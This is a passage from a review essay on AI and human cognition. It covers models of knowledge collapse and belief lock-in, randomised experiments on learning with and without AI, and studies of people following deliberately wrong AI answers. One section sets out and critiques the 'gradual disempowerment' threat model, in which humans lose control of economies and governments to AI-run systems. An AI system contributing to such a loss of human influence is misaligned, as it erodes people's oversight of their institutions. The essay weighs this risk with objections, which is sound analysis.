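*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the same term for a different process, in which people stop producing knowledge because AI has removed their main reason to study. In the paper's model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of what is happening in the patient. Studying produces both, but people study mainly for their own case, because everyone else shares the benefit of what they add to general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets her own system working, but writing up the solution mostly helps strangers.

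Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge and *Y* the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case. In the simplest version, her payoff is

*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − the cost of her effort,

where *G* is the chance that a guess comes close enough to the truth. *Y* grows with her effort and with the accuracy of the AI's advice. Better advice therefore leaves less for her effort to add. The multiplication means that knowing her own case is worthless without general knowledge, so a fall in *X* discourages effort as well. General knowledge in the next period, *X*′, follows

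1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *s*) + *d*,

where *s* is what everyone's studying adds and *d* is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. If *d* is 0.05 and studying adds 10 units each period, *X* settles at 10. If studying adds only 1 unit, *X* settles at 4. A 90% cut in the contribution thus costs 60% of the knowledge, which is a serious loss but not a collapse.

Whether knowledge disappears altogether depends on how sharply people cut their effort when its reward falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. When general knowledge is already scarce, halving it reduces the reward for studying to about 71% of its previous level, and the effort needed to maintain the remaining knowledge to a quarter. If the elasticity is 4, people also cut their effort to a quarter (0.71⁴ ≈ 0.25), which is just enough to maintain what remains. If the elasticity is higher, they cut their effort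 further, so knowledge and the reward for studying keep falling, and knowledge shrinks towards zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that below an elasticity of 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, although more accurate AI advice lowers that level. Above 4, a society can either keep a high level of knowledge or fall to zero, depending on how much it starts with, and if the AI's advice is accurate enough, it falls to zero from any starting point. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, there is a level of AI accuracy beyond which better advice lowers long-run welfare. The model implies that regulators could raise welfare by deliberately making AI's personal advice less accurate. Pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps, but with strongly diminishing returns. In very large communities, the level of AI accuracy that triggers collapse grows only with the logarithm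 of the community's size, so going from a thousand people to a million would roughly double it.

The result depends on new general knowledge coming from human effort. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI can make discoveries where a machine can check the answer, as in formal mathematics. When they add AI discoveries to the model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it, provided AI can't fully replace what people contribute. They also let AI improve the pooling of human knowledge, and find that general knowledge still dwindles when the advice is very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough.

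*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible. An elasticity above 4 would be very high, since most estimates of how much individual workers change their hours when their pay changes are below 1, though curiosity and professional pride may make studying quite different from paid work. *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, an essay written in response to the model, criticises its assumption of identical generations that never overlap. The essay argues that including grandmothers, who live alongside younger generations in real societies, would change the model's central results about stability. The finding that better advice can reduce shared knowledge therefore has stronger support than the possibility of a total collapse.

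### Feedback between users and models

Knowledge can also stop improving because people become too sure of what they already believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) defines lock-in as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population. In its mathematical model, lock-in has two causes, a feedback loop between people and AI, and too much trust in the AI's output.

Suppose 100 people each measure the height of a mountain once, and an AI system averages their results. Each person then treats the AI's estimate as new evidence and combines it with her own measurement, which makes her as confident as if she had 101 measurements. If the system surveys the 100 people again and treats their answers as independent, it will count 10,100 measurements when there are still only 100. Its apparent margin of error will be about ten times too small. A new and better measurement will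 then hardly change the estimate, so if the first average was wrong, the error will persist for everyone.

This assumes that people and systems repeatedly count the same evidence. A user who knew that the AI was repeating what she and her neighbours had told it would give its answers less weight, and a developer who tracked where data came from could avoid some double counting. In simulations, Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of beliefs fell before lock-in was complete, so a loss of variety could serve as an early warning. They also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions. They describe this as partial support. A new version may change what people talk about for many reasons, and a narrower set of topics doesn't mean that anyone believes something false.

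The design of the AI system also affects the risk. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a slower-updating system can reliably improve learning across a broad range of conditions, but one that updates too quickly can't, however its developers weight the training data. They also found that replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one worsens people's learning about at least one thing.

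Users can break the loop by checking. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that began from a puzzle called Rogers' paradox. Copying others takes less effort than finding things out, so more and more people copy, until the copied information is so out of date that the population is no better off than if everyone had learned alone. The paradox remained when the researchers added an AI system that tracks the population's average belief, but it disappeared when they let people learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. That remedy requires cognitive resilience, since people must notice the failure and still know how to find the answer. Collins and colleagues also studied how reliance can erode people's ability to learn.

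### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if they reasoned as well as ever. They do not assume that AI systems rebel or deceive anyone. Their argument, which 80,000 Hours sets out in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems serve human interests reasonably well today.
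2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thinking.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thinking, the systems will have less reason to serve people.
4. Competition will push organisations to make the switch anyway, because those that keep people in key roles will lose to those that don't.
5. The systems affect one another, so if one stops serving people, others are more likely to follow.
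6. People could therefore lose their influence bit by bit, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

Workers can influence the economy by refusing to work and by spending their wages, which gives companies a reason to make what workers want. If AI did nearly all jobs more cheaply, a strike would threaten nobody. Most people would also have less to spend, unless they owned shares or had other income, so companies would increasingly produce for the owners of AI and for one another.

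Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and people can refuse. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages can't ignore a general strike for long, but one funded mainly by taxes from data centres might be able to. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens' work and consent. These states are often less democratic, although Norway shows that oil wealth and democracy can coexist, at least where democracy came first.

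The argument about culture is less familiar. People have always created and passed on culture, so a way of life that left its followers unable to support themselves tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, calls it a great point that this constraint would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete. AI could then produce and spread stories, fashions and ideologies that don't help people live well. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies using AI to make ever more addictive entertainment, which changes what people want and eventually how they vote.

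These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for looser rules, and AI-made media could persuade voters to accept them. Nobody would need to intend the outcome. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. The directors still have the legal right to decide, but overruling the AI would lose shareholders too much money.

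### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Critics can dispute how much influence people have had because their labour was needed. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other political scientists have questioned this, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most policies. If Gilens and Page are right, that influence was smaller than the argument suggests. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument requires only that people have some influence now and that AI would reduce it.

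Retired people are a harder case for the second step. Most of them no longer work, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote. This suggests that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. The evidence is inconclusive, because these countries still depend on the work of the pensioners' adult children. No country has yet tested whether elections still constrain a government that depends on hardly anyone's work.

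The argument also depends on continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine this uninterrupted progress with a gradual loss of human power. But the loss of power may interrupt the progress. Mass unemployment could bring governments to power that tax or restrict AI, and political unrest could disrupt the factories and power supplies that AI depends on. However, a country that feared falling behind its rivals might keep building AI despite these problems.

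In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving fast and to be transformative, but argue that its effects will arrive only as quickly as people and organisations can change. AI may speed up the search for new drugs, for instance, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they called transformative but "normal".

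If Kapoor and colleagues are right that human and organisational limits will slow AI's effects, courts, unions and parliaments have more time to respond than forecasts of sudden change allow. This weakens predictions of a rapid loss of control more than predictions of a gradual one, since competing companies could remove these obstacles one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues still don't expect existing institutions to cope unaided. They want serious reforms and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that institutions must adapt, but the two groups differ over how much time there is and how much these limits will slow AI's effects.

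80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important but is very uncertain about how likely it is. It also lists some other doubts. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or people might lose some influence without any catastrophe. Whether AI helps depends on whom it works for. An assistant that warned a town about a bad contract would strengthen its residents' control, but a company that stood to profit from the contract might have a better assistant.

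A more fundamental objection is that losing power might not be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution and that people don't generally regard this as bad. He suggested that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could likewise be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who had their own reasons to want secure property and fair courts, and many aristocrats kept their houses. The comparison depends on whether institutions run by AI would have a lasting reason to protect people who could no longer strike, withhold taxes or vote them out.

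## Randomised experiments on learning and skill

Several of the models above assume that people who get answers from AI learn less for themselves. Randomised experiments that end with a test taken without AI can check this. Some have found that using AI reduced learning and others that it increased it, and differences between the experiments help explain when AI gets in the way of learning.

### Experiments that found a loss

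The best-known experiment is the Turkish one that the UN panel cited. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on about 1,000 high-school pupils who had four 90-minute mathematics sessions over a semester. In each session the pupils practised and then took an exam without help. One group practised with a textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

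Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that, during practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the textbook group and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. The average score was low, so the 17% drop was only about 5 marks out of 100, based on the loss of 0.19 SD given in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

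PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot copied GPT-4's mistakes onto their practice sheets without understanding them. They also misjudged how much they had learned, so they had little reason to change their habits. Newer models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, which would improve the copied answers, but pupils who copy them would still get no practice.

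Unlike the plain chatbot, GPT Tutor withheld answers and drew on teachers' guidance, so the experiment can't show which of these differences protected the pupils. The tutor more than doubled their practice scores but didn't improve their exam scores.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, based on three online experiments with 1,222 US adults in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the AI every solution in advance, so a user who typed "answer?" got the right one. They then removed the sidebar without warning and set everyone three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 74% and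 skipped 11%. Participants were not penalised for skipping or for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

This first result has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could meet the second requirement by copying its answers, so the exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. On the extreme assumption that everyone excluded would have failed all three test problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55%, and the gap would disappear.

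Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, whom they screened with three easy problems before anyone had AI. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of solutions that group had already seen, and removed the sidebar when the AI group lost access to AI. This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the comparison group 77%, a difference of about one problem for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10% and the comparison group 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24, meaning a gap at least this large would appear in 24% of such experiments if AI had no effect).

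The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. After five questions with AI, participants answered 76% of the next three correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the comparison group. This was the smallest of the three experiments, with 168 people in the final analysis. It is also the main evidence that AI made people give up, so that claim is less well supported than the claim that they solved fewer problems.

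In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI:

| Main use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the comparison group, which solved 77% of the problems. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it worked unaided, just like the comparison group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more. They were probably better at fractions or more determined in some way that three easy problems didn't reveal, and the same may be true of the people who asked for hints.

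A quarter of an hour is too short for adults to forget fractions, so these experiments didn't measure deskilling. The people with AI had practised less and may also have been less willing to work. Liu and colleagues suggest, without having tested either explanation, that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do.

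Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied something closer to training at work. They had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code, and randomly chose who could use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without it and saved no significant time. The percentage matches the Turkish one, but this loss was almost four times as large relative to the spread of scores, at 0.74 standard deviations (SD). With so few participants the estimate is rough, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The developers who delegated the work to AI scored lowest, and those who asked it to explain the code did better, though here too they had chosen their own approach.

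### Experiments that found a gain

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective US college. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. All of them could search the web and read a short introduction, but only a randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of that half did. The students then took a test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without AI. The researchers hadn't told them to expect further tests, and none of them reported studying for one.

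Students with access to AI scored higher on both tests. On the first, they answered 63.5% of questions correctly, against 56.3% for the other students, a gain of 0.28 SD. A week later, they answered 53.9% correctly against 50.0%, a gain of 0.21 SD (*p* = 0.068). The first test had five questions and the second had ten, so each gap is about 0.4 of a question. Their second essays were also somewhat better, by 0.24 SD, and no more alike than the other students' essays.

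The gain on the first test may be partly due to cheating. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules during that test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the gain fell to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating did not affect that result, though it is less certain statistically.

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 other randomised experiments on students, all of which had a comparison group without AI and a test that students took unaided. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin don't qualify because their participants weren't students. Many of the 14 were small. Among the four largest, one in Sierra Leone and one in Nigeria found gains of about a quarter of an SD, the Turkish one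 found a loss from the plain chatbot, and one in Nottingham found no clear effect. Because the results vary so much, a school can infer little from the average about what effect to expect.

The trial in Sierra Leone was also one of the longest. Teachers in some of its 48 mathematics classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, and discussed the work as a class. They gained 0.26 SD more than pupils who had ordinary lessons. The trial tested the chatbot and this way of teaching together, so some of the gain may have come from pair work or better-planned lessons. Google helped to run the trial.

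In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues describe an experiment at Harvard with 194 physics students, who learned either from an AI tutor built for the course or in a well-taught class where they solved problems in groups with an instructor. The students learned more from the AI tutor, perhaps twice as much, according to Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). This shows that a carefully designed AI system can teach well, but not how much students would learn from an ordinary chatbot that does their homework on request.

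AI can also teach people who are already working. Autor and colleagues (2026) studied patent lawyers who used an AI drafting assistant and later worked without it. Contractor and Reyes report that the senior lawyers' unassisted work improved but the junior lawyers' did not. Perhaps senior lawyers learn by spotting where the AI's phrasing is better than their own, while junior lawyers can't yet tell. If so, less experienced workers would learn less from AI. But Cruces and colleagues (2026) found that adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI, so prior expertise isn't always necessary.

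### Tutors with guardrails

Experiments since the Turkish one have been less encouraging about guardrails as a remedy. The table shows five experiments that Contractor and Reyes describe. In each, one group used AI freely and another used it with some restriction or guidance. The numbers are effects, in standard deviations, on a later test taken without AI, compared with students who had no AI.

| Students and subject | Restriction or guidance | Free use | Restricted or guided use |
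|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish pupils, mathematics | Hints instead of answers | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | A structured way of writing prompts | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Berlin university students, economics | No AI for the first ten minutes | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Nottingham university students, Esperanto | Written advice on using AI to learn | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Munich university students, programming | A specially designed tutor in place of ChatGPT | −0.01 | −0.07 |

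Guardrails helped a great deal in one of five experiments, prevented a loss in another and had no visible benefit in the other three. In a separate count of six experiments that steered some students towards learning with the same AI tool, Contractor and Reyes found that four improved later scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

Withholding answers can even reduce learning. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave some US college students the correct answer and an explanation immediately, and gave others encouragement and hints first. The first group did better on the later test, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the evidence for Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November. An older experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, also found that students learned from worked solutions that ChatGPT had written.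 People can evidently learn from seeing an answer if they read why it is right.

An AI tutor can also slow students down. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) added one that gave hints and explanations to a mathematics practice platform used by 6,997 pupils in 20 US schools. Pupils with the tutor completed fewer questions and learned no more overall. It helped with only one practised type of question, and only when pupils had to answer three in a row correctly before moving on.

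Human supervision is another kind of guardrail. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK schools. Expert tutors checked every message drafted by Google's LearnLM before a pupil saw it, and approved the vast majority without changes. These pupils did at least as well as those who chatted only with human tutors. Since both groups had tutors, the trial can't show how pupils would have done without a tutor.

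### How far to trust the pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, so it would normally be the best guide to such mixed evidence. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education had found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found basic errors in the underlying studies. In one study, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. In another, the benefit was that students felt less anxious after talking to a chatbot. Some studies cited papers that don't exist.

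According to NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, O'Neill concluded that none of the 14 meta-analyses provided a valid basis for its claims. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that a Springer Nature journal has retracted another widely cited meta-analysis, which combined 51 studies and reported large benefits from ChatGPT. The 25 meta-analyses O'Neill didn't examine may not be as bad. But *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which covers 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, also found severe publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones.

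Another common mistake is to test people while they still have AI, which mixes their performance with the AI's. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* lists this among the field's main measurement problems. Contractor and Reyes avoided it by including only unassisted tests in their average, but publication bias could still skew the result.

The economist David Deming makes the best case for optimism in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026). He writes that in January he could find only a few good studies, which clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read 75, most of them randomised, and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or showing no effect, and 10 as negative. To check for publication bias, he looked at the 14 studies he could confirm were pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had published their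 plans before collecting data. Nine of these (64%) were positive, almost the same share as among all 75 (65%).

The check is reassuring but weak. With 14 studies, the true share of positive results could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 87%. Researchers who pre-register a study may also never write up a disappointing result, and counting studies gives an experiment with 60 students the same weight as one with 6,000. Still, unlike the meta-analyses that O'Neill audited, Deming's list consists mainly of recent randomised trials. Deming also argues that the negative results have received more publicity. One example is the small experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which attracted worldwide coverage after 83% of the people who wrote essays with ChatGPT couldn't quote a line from them, compared with 11% of the others. But the ChatGPT users haven't necessarily become worse writers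 just because they can't recall a text they barely wrote.

Walker and colleagues were stricter than Deming, accepting only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education as strong evidence of cause and effect. Of those, 42 were about tools for students. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use improves learning consistently. AI also often made learning more enjoyable for students without increasing how much they learned. Their review has gaps too, as it draws mainly on preprints, and only five of the 28 newly added studies of student tools took place in US schools. The pooled evidence is good enough to reject both the claim that AI always harms learning and the claim that it reliably improves it, but too mixed to support a single figure for AI's effect.

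### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be who does the mental work. Contractor and Reyes read their students' ChatGPT conversations and found that 61% of the users had worked with the AI, such as by asking it to explain a concept. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. While they had AI, the students who handed over the work wrote essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the comparison group's, but a week later they had no advantage. However, this group had only about six students, and they chose how to use the AI rather than being assigned to use it that way.

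The tasks also encourage different uses of AI. A fraction problem has one answer, which a user can copy in seconds, as most of Liu's participants did. A student who has to write about gene editing and then take a test on it has good reason to ask how it works, especially if she can win money for correct answers. The Middlebury students could, while Liu's participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did. In ordinary coursework, students seem to use AI in both ways. In a survey cited by *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), 54% of US science and engineering students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

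Teachers may also use AI to skip work. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave a random group of secondary teachers in Türkiye a chatbot for lesson planning and other tasks. The teachers mostly used it to produce materials, which they barely edited. Their pupils became less motivated and confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

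Study time matters as well. At Middlebury both groups spent the full session learning, so students with AI could use the time they saved on writing to read and search. Outside a laboratory, many would finish early. Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users did worse, but they also reported spending only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the other group. If learning is proportional to time, each hour with ChatGPT would have had to be about 80% more productive for the two groups to learn the same amount. The lower scores could therefore mean that AI made each hour of study less effective, or that it made each hour moderately more effective but led students to study much less.

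Records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, suggest that this happens in ordinary coursework, though they don't come from a randomised experiment. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, their odds of getting a text problem right fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. A student who used to get 80% right would drop to 75%. A study of Chinese secondary pupils similarly found the losses concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest.

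A student who saves two hours on a presentation by using AI and spends them on statistics may learn more in total, but a test on the presentation would not measure what they learned about statistics.

The timing of the test seems to explain less. A test straight after students lose access to the AI may pick up annoyance or a lack of warm-up, which would exaggerate the loss. An immediate test can also exaggerate a gain, because students soon forget some of what they have just read. But later tests haven't consistently reversed the immediate results. The Middlebury gain lasted at least a week, although it may have shrunk. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught 69 young beginners to program, and those who had used AI did no better at first but possibly somewhat better after a week. In Barcaui's experiment, students who had used AI did worse after 45 days. These experiments also differed in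 task, study time and type of AI use, so it isn't yet clear how much of the disagreement comes from timing.

### From minutes to years

Liu's participants used AI for a few minutes, whereas a student may use it for a whole degree. Years of use might do little lasting damage if the effect on effort wears off overnight, but the damage could build up if, as Liu and colleagues suspect, each quick answer makes the next unaided problem feel harder. People might also adapt. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI would raise their scores on the later test. Students who hadn't been allowed to use AI expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, whereas those allowed to use it estimated 3.0 points, close to the actual 3.9. People may therefore learn from experience to expect less of AI, though they won't necessarily rely on it less.

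The gains are just as hard to extrapolate to longer periods or other skills. Middlebury students who had learned without AI answered 57% of questions correctly on the first test and 50% a week later. People forget much of what they learn in 35 minutes however they learn it, so a small advantage after a week is weak evidence of what students will know when they graduate. A test on gene editing also doesn't measure whether a student is getting better or worse at starting an unfamiliar problem without help.

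None of these experiments tested how much of a skill people keep when they have practised it for years and then leave it to AI for a long time. Most tested whether using AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place, and the longest of these lasted months. A trial lasting years would be difficult to sustain. More than 80% of Middlebury students were already using AI in 2025, and few of them would give it up for an entire degree to be in a comparison group.

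## Experiments on judgement when AI gives the answer

Many people now make decisions with an AI system's answer in front of them, and how well they do depends on whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Tests without AI measure only what people can do alone, so to study this, researchers give people a system that is sometimes wrong, or that favours one side of an argument, and record whether they check its answers, copy them or come to share its opinions.

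### When following AI makes sense

Copying an AI system's answers can be rational. Suppose a bookkeeper correctly judges whether an expense is tax-deductible 70% of the time, and her AI system is right 90% of the time. She would make fewer mistakes and save time by always following it.

Then the tax rules change. She keeps up with them, but the adviser's accuracy drops to 60%. If she doesn't notice and goes on following it, she gets 60 decisions right, ten fewer than if she had worked alone. She could protect herself by reading every answer critically. Suppose that she then corrects half of the adviser's mistakes but also wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers:

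| What the bookkeeper does | Right decisions out of 100, adviser 90% accurate | Right decisions out of 100, adviser 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 70 | 70 |
| Always follows the adviser | 90 | 60 |
| Reads each answer critically | 90.5 | 77 |

While the adviser is good, critical reading gives her an average of only half a correct decision more per hundred, which is hardly worth the effort. After the adviser's accuracy drops, it gives her 17 more. The better the adviser, the less reason she has to keep up the habit that would protect her if it got worse. Spot checks are a safeguard that takes less effort. If she looked up ten of the 100 answers in the official guidance, she would find three or more mistakes about 83% of the time with the worse adviser, but only about 7% with the better one.

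The bookkeeper relies on the adviser sensibly if she has grounds for trusting it and would stop if those grounds disappeared. If she would adopt its answers regardless, that is cognitive surrender. Her decisions look the same in both cases as long as the adviser works well, so experimenters have to make it give wrong answers to tell the two apart.

### Following wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on people's judgement when AI gives them an answer. The experiments were run at the University of Pennsylvania and online, with 1,372 people in all. Participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

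Participants with AI could consult ChatGPT inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in person. Those with AI consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

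The 80% figure makes people look more gullible than they were. Someone who works out that the ball costs 10 cents, asks the AI and gets the same answer counts as having followed it, although she would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy is a better guide to the harm. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved in the first experiment and in the third, which tested rewards and feedback:

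| Group | No AI | AI available, gives right answer | AI available, gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first experiment, wrong answers from the AI lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points and right ones raised it by 25. Since the AI was right about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it. But confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and it was not clearly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the AI.

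In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points without AI and 13 with it. Hurried participants followed the AI's wrong answers 72% of the time, about as often as unhurried ones (75%). Frequent users in a hurry solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right, but only 12% when it was wrong. People short of time therefore benefit especially from good advice, but have trouble recovering from bad advice.

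In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. Because the first group got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback may well have mattered more, since it shows people that their adviser makes mistakes, which the bookkeeper didn't know.

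These people also did much better on the one puzzle they attempted without AI. When the AI was wrong, they scored 19 points lower than they did alone, while the group without rewards or feedback scored 12 points lower. They caught more of the AI's mistakes, but using an AI that was right half the time no longer helped them overall, since they solved 63% of the puzzles with it, about the same as without it. The comparison with working alone is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without AI.

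### Not admitting ignorance

Most such experiments require people to give an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let them decline. The researchers asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI system they used would almost always be wrong.

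Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a repeat of the experiment, the share fell from 44% to 3%. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Money made a small difference. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50% sure. In one experiment with these stakes, participants with AI still declined just 2% of the questions and got 17% right, which cost them about 6 cents a question. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically,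 as AI summaries now do in search engines.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation. But participants had no way of knowing how bad it was. The researchers also tried some of the questions on three leading chatbots, which were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone whose own chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to trust another one, so the experiments don't prove that people had stopped thinking. They do show that a fluent answer can make people stop saying "I don't know", which would otherwise have prompted a colleague or a doctor to look further.

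### Who catches the mistakes

Many organisations plan to manage AI's errors by having a person review its work. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this approach with a realistic office task. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether each figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the mistakes.

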